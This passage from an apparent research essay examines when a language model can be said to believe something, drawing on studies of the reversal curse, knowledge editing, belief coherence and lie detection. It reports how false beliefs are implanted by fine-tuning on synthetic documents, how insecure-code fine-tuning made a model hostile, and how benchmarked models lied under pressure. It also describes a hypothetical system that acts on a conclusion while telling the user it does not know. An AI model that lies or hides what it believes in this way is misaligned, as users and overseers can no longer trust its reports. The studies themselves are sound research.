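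Evidence from larger models suggests that the missing answer is often stored in the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about 26–34% of them.

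GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it. Letting GPT-5 reason first reduced the difference between directions from nine percentage points to two.

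A multiple-choice question includes the answer, so the model only has to recognize it, just as Stalnaker's 43 × 37 = 1591 is easier to confirm than to find. Whether GPT-5 believes the reversed fact therefore depends on whether the observer has in mind the ability to recognize it or the ability to produce it. If she wants to know whether GPT-5 will mention Alice when someone asks about Bob's family, the multiple-choice result is the wrong evidence.

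Smaller models can fail at a more basic step. A model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts in one direction and found that it almost never answered the reversed questions. After they changed the training data, the model answered half of them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had overcome the curse and found signs that they had stored the two directions as separate entries. These models may therefore be recalling the reversed fact rather than inferring it from the original.

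An observer must also check that the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid inverse. Anyone who knows that Ana admires Ben can infer that Ana is one of Ben's admirers, but not that Ben admires Ana.

### Changing a fact and its consequences

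If a system derives its answers from what it has stored, changing one stored fact should change the answers that depend on it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of editing a model so that it names Trump instead of Biden as the US president. The model should then name a different First Lady but the same capital.

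Methods that edit a model's weights mostly fail this test. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on a 2024 benchmark called RippleEdits after 100 separate edits of facts about well-known subjects. Models edited with a method called AlphaEdit gave the new answer every time the question used another name for the subject, but they answered only 21% of questions about logical consequences correctly. On two kinds of question that combined the edited fact with another, they scored 48% and 0%.

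Whether some of these cases are failures depends on what counts as a consequence. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. *ChainEdit* calls this a logical inconsistency, applying the rule that someone's mother is her father's spouse. But parents may be divorced or unmarried, so a model could accept the edit and reasonably keep its belief about Rose. An observer can't tell which answers should change unless she knows which beliefs supported them, as with Abe and Bob, who held the same views on the steel subsidy but revised them differently.

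In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared a persuasive instruction in the prompt, direct editing with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true.

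They then gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and they left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the models to use most of the false claims in such tasks, but direct editing did not.

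When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned ones usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model. A model can therefore draw conclusions from a claim without believing it, as people do when they reason from a supposition. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, in the same way, and letting it write up to 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference. In one case it noted that 350 °F is common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

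I doubt that the fine-tuned models derived all of their conclusions. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and this description included some of the claim's implications. A model asked about bakery safety may have read the answer in training. The rough estimates are better evidence of derivation, because the documents are less likely to have contained them. For example, models that believed a false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

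### Order and repetition of premises

When an observer runs a copy of a system to find out what the system believes, restating something the system already believes must not change anything (Kaplan and Schubert's closure condition), and the order of the premises must not matter (commutativity).

With written reasoning switched off, language models violate closure. The models in *ImplicitHop* knew every fact in the chains, but they combined those facts far more often when the prompt restated them. An observer might find that a model knows six facts, put all six into a copy's prompt and get the right conclusion. She may then attribute to the original a belief it would fail to express. She made the same mistake with the travel program when she typed in p2. Restating the facts in the prompt should make less difference if the model can write out its reasoning, because it can then restate them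 itself.

The order of the premises also affects how well models reason. *Order Matters!* (2024) summarises earlier findings that models reason best when the premises appear in the same order as in a proof, and that shuffling them can reduce accuracy by more than 30%. Later work found that changing the order can help or hurt. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that most of the tested models committed significantly fewer fallacies when the premises were reversed.

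These results count against commutativity. However, the condition applies only to sentences that a system comes to believe without giving up other beliefs, and a model may suppose the premises of a puzzle without believing them.

A model that reaches the same conclusion from every ordering may still represent the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with one to eight billion parameters the same problems in 50 different orders. The models that solved more problems also distinguished the orders more clearly in their internal states. The correlation was strong for two-step problems but inconclusive for three-step ones after allowing for model size. So two different internal states may represent the same belief.

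A copy of a language model can still be useful if the observer gives it exactly the text that the original received. But this only repeats what the original did, and doesn't let her work out the original's other beliefs from the few she knows about.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Long written answers can also fail, even though writing out the steps has so far looked like the remedy. In 2025, researchers disagreed about what such failures on the Tower of Hanoi meant. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

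*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, begin to fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when it has seven or eight disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long list of moves. In what the comment calls a preliminary test, several of the models were asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves. They almost always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a widely held version of the objection, that a model gives up because the full solution wouldn't fit into its answer.

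*The Illusion of Thinking* answers that the failures begin well within the models' limits. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar case in which Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. The model continued making invalid moves until step 63 and then reported that it had finished.

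I think both sides are partly right. A limit on output would explain why a model can't list the moves for 15 disks, but not why it makes an illegal move after 40 legal ones. But an early mistake doesn't show that the model lacks the method. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its accuracy will still collapse as the puzzle grows. It will complete a seven-disk solution about 28% of the time, an eight-disk solution about 8%, and a ten-disk solution almost never. Its first mistake will usually come within the first 100 moves.

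The short program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have memorised the solution. An observer could learn more by showing the model the position just before its mistake and asking only for the next move. If the model answers correctly from many such positions, it can probably work out how to continue, and made its mistakes because it lost track of the disks during the long answer.

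### When a failure shows that a belief is missing

Some of these failures justify saying that a model doesn't believe something, while others justify saying only that the model didn't derive it on that occasion. An observer has to repeat the question under better conditions to tell them apart.

She should first ask about the premises. If the model can't supply a premise however she phrases the question, even when she gives it the passage that leads up to the fact, she can reasonably say that it doesn't believe the premise. Extra reasoning rarely helps in such cases. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

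If the model holds the premises but misses the conclusion, she should let it write out its reasoning without telling it anything new.

| What the model does | What she can say about the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fails when it answers at once, succeeds when it writes | It did not derive it here |
| Gives the bridge as its answer | It did not derive it here |
| Fails when it writes, succeeds once she restates the premises | It did not derive it here, and needed help to do so |
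| Fails even with the premises restated and ample room to write | It does not believe it, though it is committed to it |
| Affirms the opposite in every phrasing, with and without writing | It does not believe it, and probably believes the opposite |

When a model fails to derive a consequence despite having ample room to write, the failure supports "does not believe", because by Jago's principle we shouldn't ascribe beliefs to a system if its limits would prevent it from assenting to them. Even then, an observer should try several orderings of the premises before concluding that the model's limits caused the failure. The last row doesn't require a failure of reasoning, since a model fine-tuned to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F has an answer about the correct temperature, although the answer is wrong.

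Someone who relied on a model's answer may take little comfort in hearing that the model only failed to derive the consequence on that occasion. Suppose Ana's travel assistant is a language model that has to reply in one word. It knows everything in the travel program's belief base, and with a paragraph of working it would conclude that she misses her train. On Soysal's account, whether it already believes this depends on how long we let it take to answer. It does if we allow it a paragraph, but not if we allow it only one word, which is all that Ana will get.

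## Do a language model's answers fit a single state of belief?

Ana's travel assistant may show more of what it can derive if it writes a paragraph before answering, but its answers to different questions can still disagree. Suppose it puts the chance that Ana misses her train at 60%, then advises her to refuse a bet that pays her €2 if she misses it and costs her €1 if she catches it. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × €2 − 0.4 × €1 = €0.80 on average. An observer might conclude that the assistant doesn't believe the 60% figure, that it believes it but handles bets badly, or that neither answer reflects a belief.

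Smolin and Wilder look across many of a model's answers for a latent belief, an unobserved degree of belief that an observer infers from some answers and uses to predict others. If no such degree of belief predicts the answers well, the observer gains little by saying that the model believes anything about the matter.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The study covers nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

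- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model reads the transcript of a game between language models, as one player saw it. The unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
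- **Survey experiments.** The model reads two versions of a questionnaire. The unknown is whether the average answer is higher for version A than for version B.

Each case comes with 16 questions, and every prompt asks the model to reason before it answers. Three questions ask how likely the unknown event is, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of them simply asks what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 form four sets of three, and each set presents one decision rule in three framings.

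In one set, the model should act if the probability is at least 33.3%. The table works through the three framings for two patients.

| Instruction | Patient with a 40% chance of disease | Patient with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 40% is above the threshold: screen | 30% is below it: don't screen |
| Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2: accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1: decline |
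| Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | Screening costs 0.6 on average, not screening 0.8: screen | Screening costs 0.7, not screening 0.6: don't screen |

A bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth accepting when r × p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder use r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The three framings are equivalent only for someone who cares about the average result. A cautious person could reasonably screen the first patient and still decline the bet.

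### From one number to sixteen answers

Each case gets a single number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula that connects z to the model's choice is:

*logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ greater than 0*

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model acts, for instance by screening the patient. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model treats question j and are the same for every patient.

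The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. If β is 3 and α is the logarithm of 8, the odds that the model screens the patient are 8 × (z/(1 − z))³. The chance of screening is then 11% at z = 20%, 50% at z = 33.3%, and 89% at z = 50%. This model therefore has a threshold of 33.3%, with some randomness on either side. A larger β would make the switch sharper.

Requiring β to be positive makes the formula monotone, so a higher z can only make the model more likely to act. Without a restriction like this, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single number can encode it. For example, thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns. If z were a pattern's number in a list, it would reproduce every decision without being a degree of belief in anything. A monotone formula rules out a model that screens patients at 20%, ignores them at 40% and screens them again at 60%, which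 no one who prefers screening sick patients to screening healthy ones would do on purpose.

For the question that asks for a number, the formula makes the average reported probability equal to z, so z is on the probability scale. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if language models have beliefs, it is unclear what it would mean for them to believe something more or less strongly. Smolin and Wilder answer, as interpretationists, that the strength of a belief is the number that best predicts the model's behaviour.

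### How well one number predicts

The researchers fitted the formula on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases with different responses from the model that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

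For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general ability. Their probability of acting rose only weakly and erratically with z, while the most capable models came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. If a model used one opinion to state probabilities and another to make decisions, a second number should have helped.

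An observer rarely has time to ask 16 questions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the other answers gave together, counting only the part of each score above guessing. For example, if guessing scored 0.50, the full set of answers 0.90 and the stated probability 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary.

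Some models may have scored better than they should have, because Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all 16 answers were in a readable format. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way, while GPT-5.6 Terra lost none in any domain.

### Predictable answers that ignore the instructions

A model can score well on this test while ignoring the instructions in the prompt. Suppose a model screens every patient whose chance of disease is above 50%, whatever threshold, bet or cost the prompt specifies. Its decisions follow perfectly from z, and the formula can fit them because each question has its own α and β.

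Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold in each instruction with the one the model used, meaning the value of z at which it was equally likely to act or not. Of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B deviated more. Weaker models also treated equivalent framings differently, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another description. The strongest models largely lacked these effects.

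Ana's assistant may have this fault. If it has a 70% threshold for betting, it will refuse the 2:1 bet at 60% and accept it at 80%. The observer can then attribute a single belief to it and predict both answers, although the assistant isn't applying that belief as the bet requires. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities. They leave open whether the reluctance to bet is a mistake or a form of risk aversion.

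A more demanding test replaces the separate α and β with a pair that all the parameterised decisions share:

*logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τⱼ))*

The threshold τⱼ comes from the instruction, so the observer no longer has to learn from examples how the model answers each question. Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined both tests. In the combined test, an observer might have to predict a model's bets on Werewolf after seeing it apply thresholds and costs to patients and survey experiments.

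When they inferred z from decisions, predictions for the best models still ranked nearly all cases correctly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. Less capable models became much harder to predict. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the inferred number works like a belief, because the observer has to combine it with instructions they have never seen the model follow.

### Several chains of thought from one case

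All these predictions pool answers that the model gave after reasoning separately each time. To test how much the reasoning itself matters, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five chains of thought about every case without having to commit to a number. It then gave five separate probability estimates after each chain, for a total of 750 per model and domain.

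About half the variance in the estimates for a case came from differences between chains of thought. Suppose a model gives estimates of 20% and 40% after one chain, and 40% and 60% after another. The averages are 30% and 50%, and the difference between them accounts for half the total variance. The other half comes from differences among the estimates within each chain.

An observer can't tell from the proportion alone how far apart the beliefs are. Estimates of 29% and 31% after one chain, and 31% and 33% after another, would give the same proportion, though few decisions would depend on the difference.

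In a second, more informative experiment, the two models wrote 20 chains of thought for each case and answered all 16 questions after each one. An observer could predict with some success using only answers from a different chain, but she usually did better with answers from the same chain, sometimes by a wide margin. So reasoning can shift a model's belief enough to change what it does, at least in these two models, neither of which is among the strongest in the study.

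Such differences needn't be a fault. One chain of reasoning may include something that another missed, and a reasoner with limited computation can properly change its probability as it works. Other changes are harder to justify. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model generates a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question, its probabilities drift at first, even though its own repeated answers contain no new information about the question.

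*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that tested for outright contradictions by repeating questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a changed answer. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task often did, including on questions about themselves and about AI safety. Findings from such fine-tuned models may therefore not apply to ordinary ones.

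### Model, instance or persona?

If two chains of thought lead to different probabilities, the observer has to decide what the belief belongs to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the view that it belongs to the model, because the model behaves so differently across conversations and is an abstract function that doesn't change during any of them. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, each of which handles many other conversations.

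A more promising candidate is the instance, regardless of the hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the service switches models partway through a conversation, as some do. He wants the entity we are talking with to persist through the conversation and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires.

Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models partway through a text loses internal state that isn't in the transcript. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal representations of each token, which its later passes use. A different model can't use them and has to build its own from the text. In their example, Claude has to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it represents the word "rabbit" internally before it begins the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might finish the line with a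 different rhyme.

The same thing could happen to a conclusion. Suppose the first model has worked out that Ana's bus will be late, but a second model takes over before the first has written this down. The second model has to work it out again and may fail. If it does, an observer who attributed the conclusion to the thread would wrongly expect a warning about the bus. Beckmann and Butlin see no comparable problem when the same model continues on another server, because it rebuilds almost exactly the same representations.

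Beckmann and Butlin also propose that a belief may belong to a persona, a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt across conversations. This has some support from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, as though it had taken on a different character. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that matters more for belief. Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal signal for whether a claim is true depended on the persona the model was adopting.

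Beckmann and Butlin regard the instance, the persona within an instance and the persona of the model as the three strongest candidates for having a mind. The latent-belief method can't establish which of them has one, but it can measure how well one candidate's answers predict another's. Smolin and Wilder did this for separate chains of thought but not for personas, which an observer could compare by putting the same 16 questions to a model in different roles. She should pool many conversations to predict what the assistant will tell travellers in general, but use Ana's conversation to predict whether it will warn Ana.

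### Stated probabilities and decisions that disagree

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found more disagreement between what models report and what they do. Wilder co-wrote both studies. The team tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks of 200 cases each. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of an illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

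If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, the model's diagnosis should add nothing to it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If illness is more common among those 20 than among the other 80, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test.

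To measure the size of the failure, the researchers used the model's stated probability alone to predict who was ill, then added the model's decision as a second predictor. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5–6% for the other three models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever in children, at 2%.

The branching experiment suggests a partial explanation. Yamin and colleagues took the probability and the decision from different conversations, so one instance may have put the risk at 30% while the instance that made the decision reached 45% in its own reasoning. The decision could then contain information about the patient that the reported probability lacks, even if each instance acted on its own belief. Rounding would have a similar effect. A model that rounds its estimates of 26% and 34% to 30%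 may screen only the patients at 34%.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. Results for another six were compatible with this pattern but unclear, and one combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it. An observer can therefore usually learn something about what the model will do from a stated probability, but should check this for the task at hand.

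Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, report larger failures. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet at the site's current odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market odds imply 70%. No model bet on the side its own belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not.

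The odds in this experiment may have changed the models' beliefs, because the prompt described the market as fair and a sensible forecaster may trust a market more than her own guess. Suppose she thinks an event is 60% likely and the market's odds imply 70%. If she adopts the market's estimate completely, neither side of the bet looks better, and her choice will match her earlier opinion about half the time. If she only moves to 65%, she should still bet against the event. Deference to the market could therefore explain a match rate near 50%, but not one well below it. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's study avoid this problem because their payoffs carry no information about the patient.

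Some models also seem to have had trouble with odds. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o offered even odds on its own answers 81% of the time, apparently because it misunderstood the question. But Pal and colleagues checked that most of their models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so trouble with odds can't be the whole explanation.

Other studies found that bets and choices do reflect confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their answers. They were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they bet very little.

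### Beliefs that change badly

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change with evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of diabetes. It also estimates that a certain test result occurs in 90% of people with diabetes and 10% of people without it. If the patient has this result, Bayes' theorem requires a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

Pal and colleagues compared this calculated figure with the one the models gave directly. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra information generally worsened the models' predictions of who had diabetes.

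These figures depend on how the researchers measured belief. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the researchers used the probability a model assigned to T as its degree of belief. But a model that is 60% confident may almost always answer T, just as Smolin and Wilder's strongest models acted almost every time z was above a threshold. Its probability of writing T would then be close to 100%, and would stay there if a test raised its confidence to 70%.

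The choice of confidence measure can even reverse a result. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often the models changed them. A consistent model should change its answers more often when it is less confident. They scored Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on a set of factual questions, using a scale where −1 is the worst possible score. The model scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence from token probabilities and +0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated the same answer.

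Failing to follow Bayes' theorem doesn't always make a model's conclusions worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models deviate from the theorem when they take in evidence in different ways. Some ways gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to rely on learned heuristics, which often performed better on the task. From this, the researchers infer that the models' underlying probabilities are wrong.

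In the diabetes example, suppose the test result occurs in 60% of people with diabetes and 30% of people without it, so that the correct answer is about 33%. A model that ignored its own estimates and answered 40% would violate Bayes' theorem, but it would be much closer to the truth than the 69% its estimates imply. An observer who replaced the 40% with 69% to make the model consistent would predict its behaviour less well and learn less about the patient.

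Language models still seem to update inaccurately when they have to answer without written reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports this failure in models from several families and release years.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from which models were tested. Most of the models Pal and colleagues tested are much less capable than GPT-5.6 Terra, and the weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested also behaved incoherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate the laws of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. Size can't explain everything, since the smallest model was the most consistent in Pal and colleagues' diabetes test. Room to reason also matters. Smolin and Wilder's models always had it, while the models in the diabetes test could answer with only one letter.

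The studies also apply different standards. Smolin and Wilder's measure tolerates noise and gives a high score to any number that predicts well. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) is much stricter. It takes estimates read from a model's internal states and tests them against four inequalities at once. At most 0.206% of the pairs of claims satisfied all four. But an estimate failed if it broke any inequality by more than a millionth of a percentage point, and no person's opinions would meet that standard either.

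The most important difference is how many claims each test involves. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions about a patient concern the same claim, that the patient has kidney disease. Yamin and colleagues included a test that connects several claims. If a model thinks that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that 30% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers are ill, it should give this patient a 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% chance of being ill. The models' answers were typically much less consistent with one another than those of a simple statistical method the researchers used for comparison. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one.

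*From Prompts to Posteriors* similarly found that models often violated basic rules of probability when asked about related claims in separate conversations. For example, their probabilities for all the alternatives didn't add up to 100%, or they gave a claim a lower probability than a more specific one. Stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within a single dialogue. But in a dialogue, a model has its earlier answers in context and can fit the next one to them, so its consistency may arise only during the conversation.

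### Consequences for other questions

A model can therefore have a well-defined latent belief about one claim without having worked out what follows from it. Suppose an observer asks Ana's assistant 16 questions about whether the bus will reach the station after nine, and all the answers fit a z of 90%. The observer then asks 16 more about whether Ana will miss her train, and these answers fit a z of 20%. Each set of answers is coherent on its own, but the assistant is also certain that Ana will miss her train if the bus arrives after nine, so the second z should be at least 90%.

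Smolin and Wilder's design can't detect this, because they infer a separate z for each case and never compare claims within a case. Their Werewolf games would allow such a comparison. In one example from their prompts, the focal player knows that two of the other six surviving players are werewolves, so the probabilities for those six should add up to 200%. A model that gave each of them 60% could answer all 16 questions about every player consistently, but its probabilities would add up to 360%.

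*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a structured belief. Under that definition, a model is more likely to have such a belief if it also answers questions about neighbouring facts consistently. For Ana's assistant, the observer could infer z for the bus and for the train in separate conversations and compare the two. If the numbers conflict, she can ask about the train again after the assistant has written down what it knows about the bus, to see whether it can draw the conclusion at all.

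## What if the answer is not what the system holds true?

An observer can infer what Ana's travel assistant believes from its sixteen consistent answers about her bus only if the assistant is trying to report what it believes. When it gives a wrong answer or none, it may have failed to derive the truth, derived the truth but withheld it, or been playing a role.

### Three systems that answer "I don't know"

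System A, the original travel program, stops after two rule applications and answers "I don't know" about Ana's train. System D stores the same five formulas but stops after three applications, so it derives p3, the conclusion that she misses the train. It still answers "I don't know" about the train, because its designer programmed it to affirm only conclusions that took at most two steps. It also answers "I don't know" about her interview, but that answer is sincere, because p4, the conclusion about the interview, takes four steps to derive.

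Earlier, the observer could distinguish System A from a system that lacked a rule by telling each something new, but this doesn't work on System D. Once she tells it p2, p3 is one step away and p4 is two, so it affirms both, just as System A does. Whatever she tells them, the two systems give the same answers, because System D reports exactly what a program with a limit of two would derive. A cruder program that never affirmed p3 would be easier to detect, since it would still answer "I don't know" about the train after being told p2.

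The difference might show if the programs did more than answer questions. Suppose both also manage seat reservations and release the seat of anyone they conclude will miss the train. System D releases Ana's seat while telling her that it doesn't know whether she will need it, whereas System A keeps the seat for her.

System E also derives p3, but it is running a game in which it plays a clerk on his first day who has heard only the road report. The clerk wouldn't know about the train, so System E answers "I don't know", which doesn't mislead a player who understands the game.

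| System | Has it derived p3? | Asked about Ana's train | Told that any game is over, then asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| D | Yes | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| E | Yes | "I don't know" | "Yes" |

### Asking first without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test language models for lies by first finding out what each model believes. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true. They choose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, rather than checking for this intention separately.

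Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns one proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" and can't lie about it. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Another language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims.

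The researchers tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The honesty score is the share of cases in which a model didn't lie, including those where it dodged the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore scores 73.4%, although no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

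System D would look honest on this test. It answers "I don't know" even to a neutral question, so it would count as having "no belief" about Ana's train. It would also pass if it admitted p3 when asked neutrally and kept quiet only under pressure, because Ren and colleagues deliberately test for false statements, not withheld truths.

The test assumes that a model has no reason to hide its belief when asked a neutral question. As a check, the researchers followed GPT-4o's answers by asking whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the labels for GPT-4o, but a system that hid its belief when asked neutral questions would probably also hide that it had lied.

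A model also needs as much room to reason under the pressured prompt as it had under the neutral one. Suppose Ana's assistant is allowed a paragraph to answer the neutral question and concludes that she misses her train. The pressured prompt allows only one word, so the assistant can't complete the derivation and guesses that she catches it. An observer comparing the two answers would record a lie, when the assistant had only failed to derive the truth. This matters less for a documented fact like the poverty rate, which takes little or no derivation.

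### Roles and changed beliefs

The comparison also assumes that the model holds the same belief in both conversations. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind question this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that without such examples nobody can show that a deception detector works.

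One example from Smith and colleagues comes from MASK. The prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents, describes a breach that nobody else knows about, and has the President ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, but also describes its own rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believes it is in this situation, and compare the model to an author who writes false sentences without trying to fool anyone.

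This prompt belongs to the MASK category in which the prompt supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark includes no neutral questions in that category. The benchmark instead assumes that the model believes the facts in the prompt, but here that belief is in doubt.

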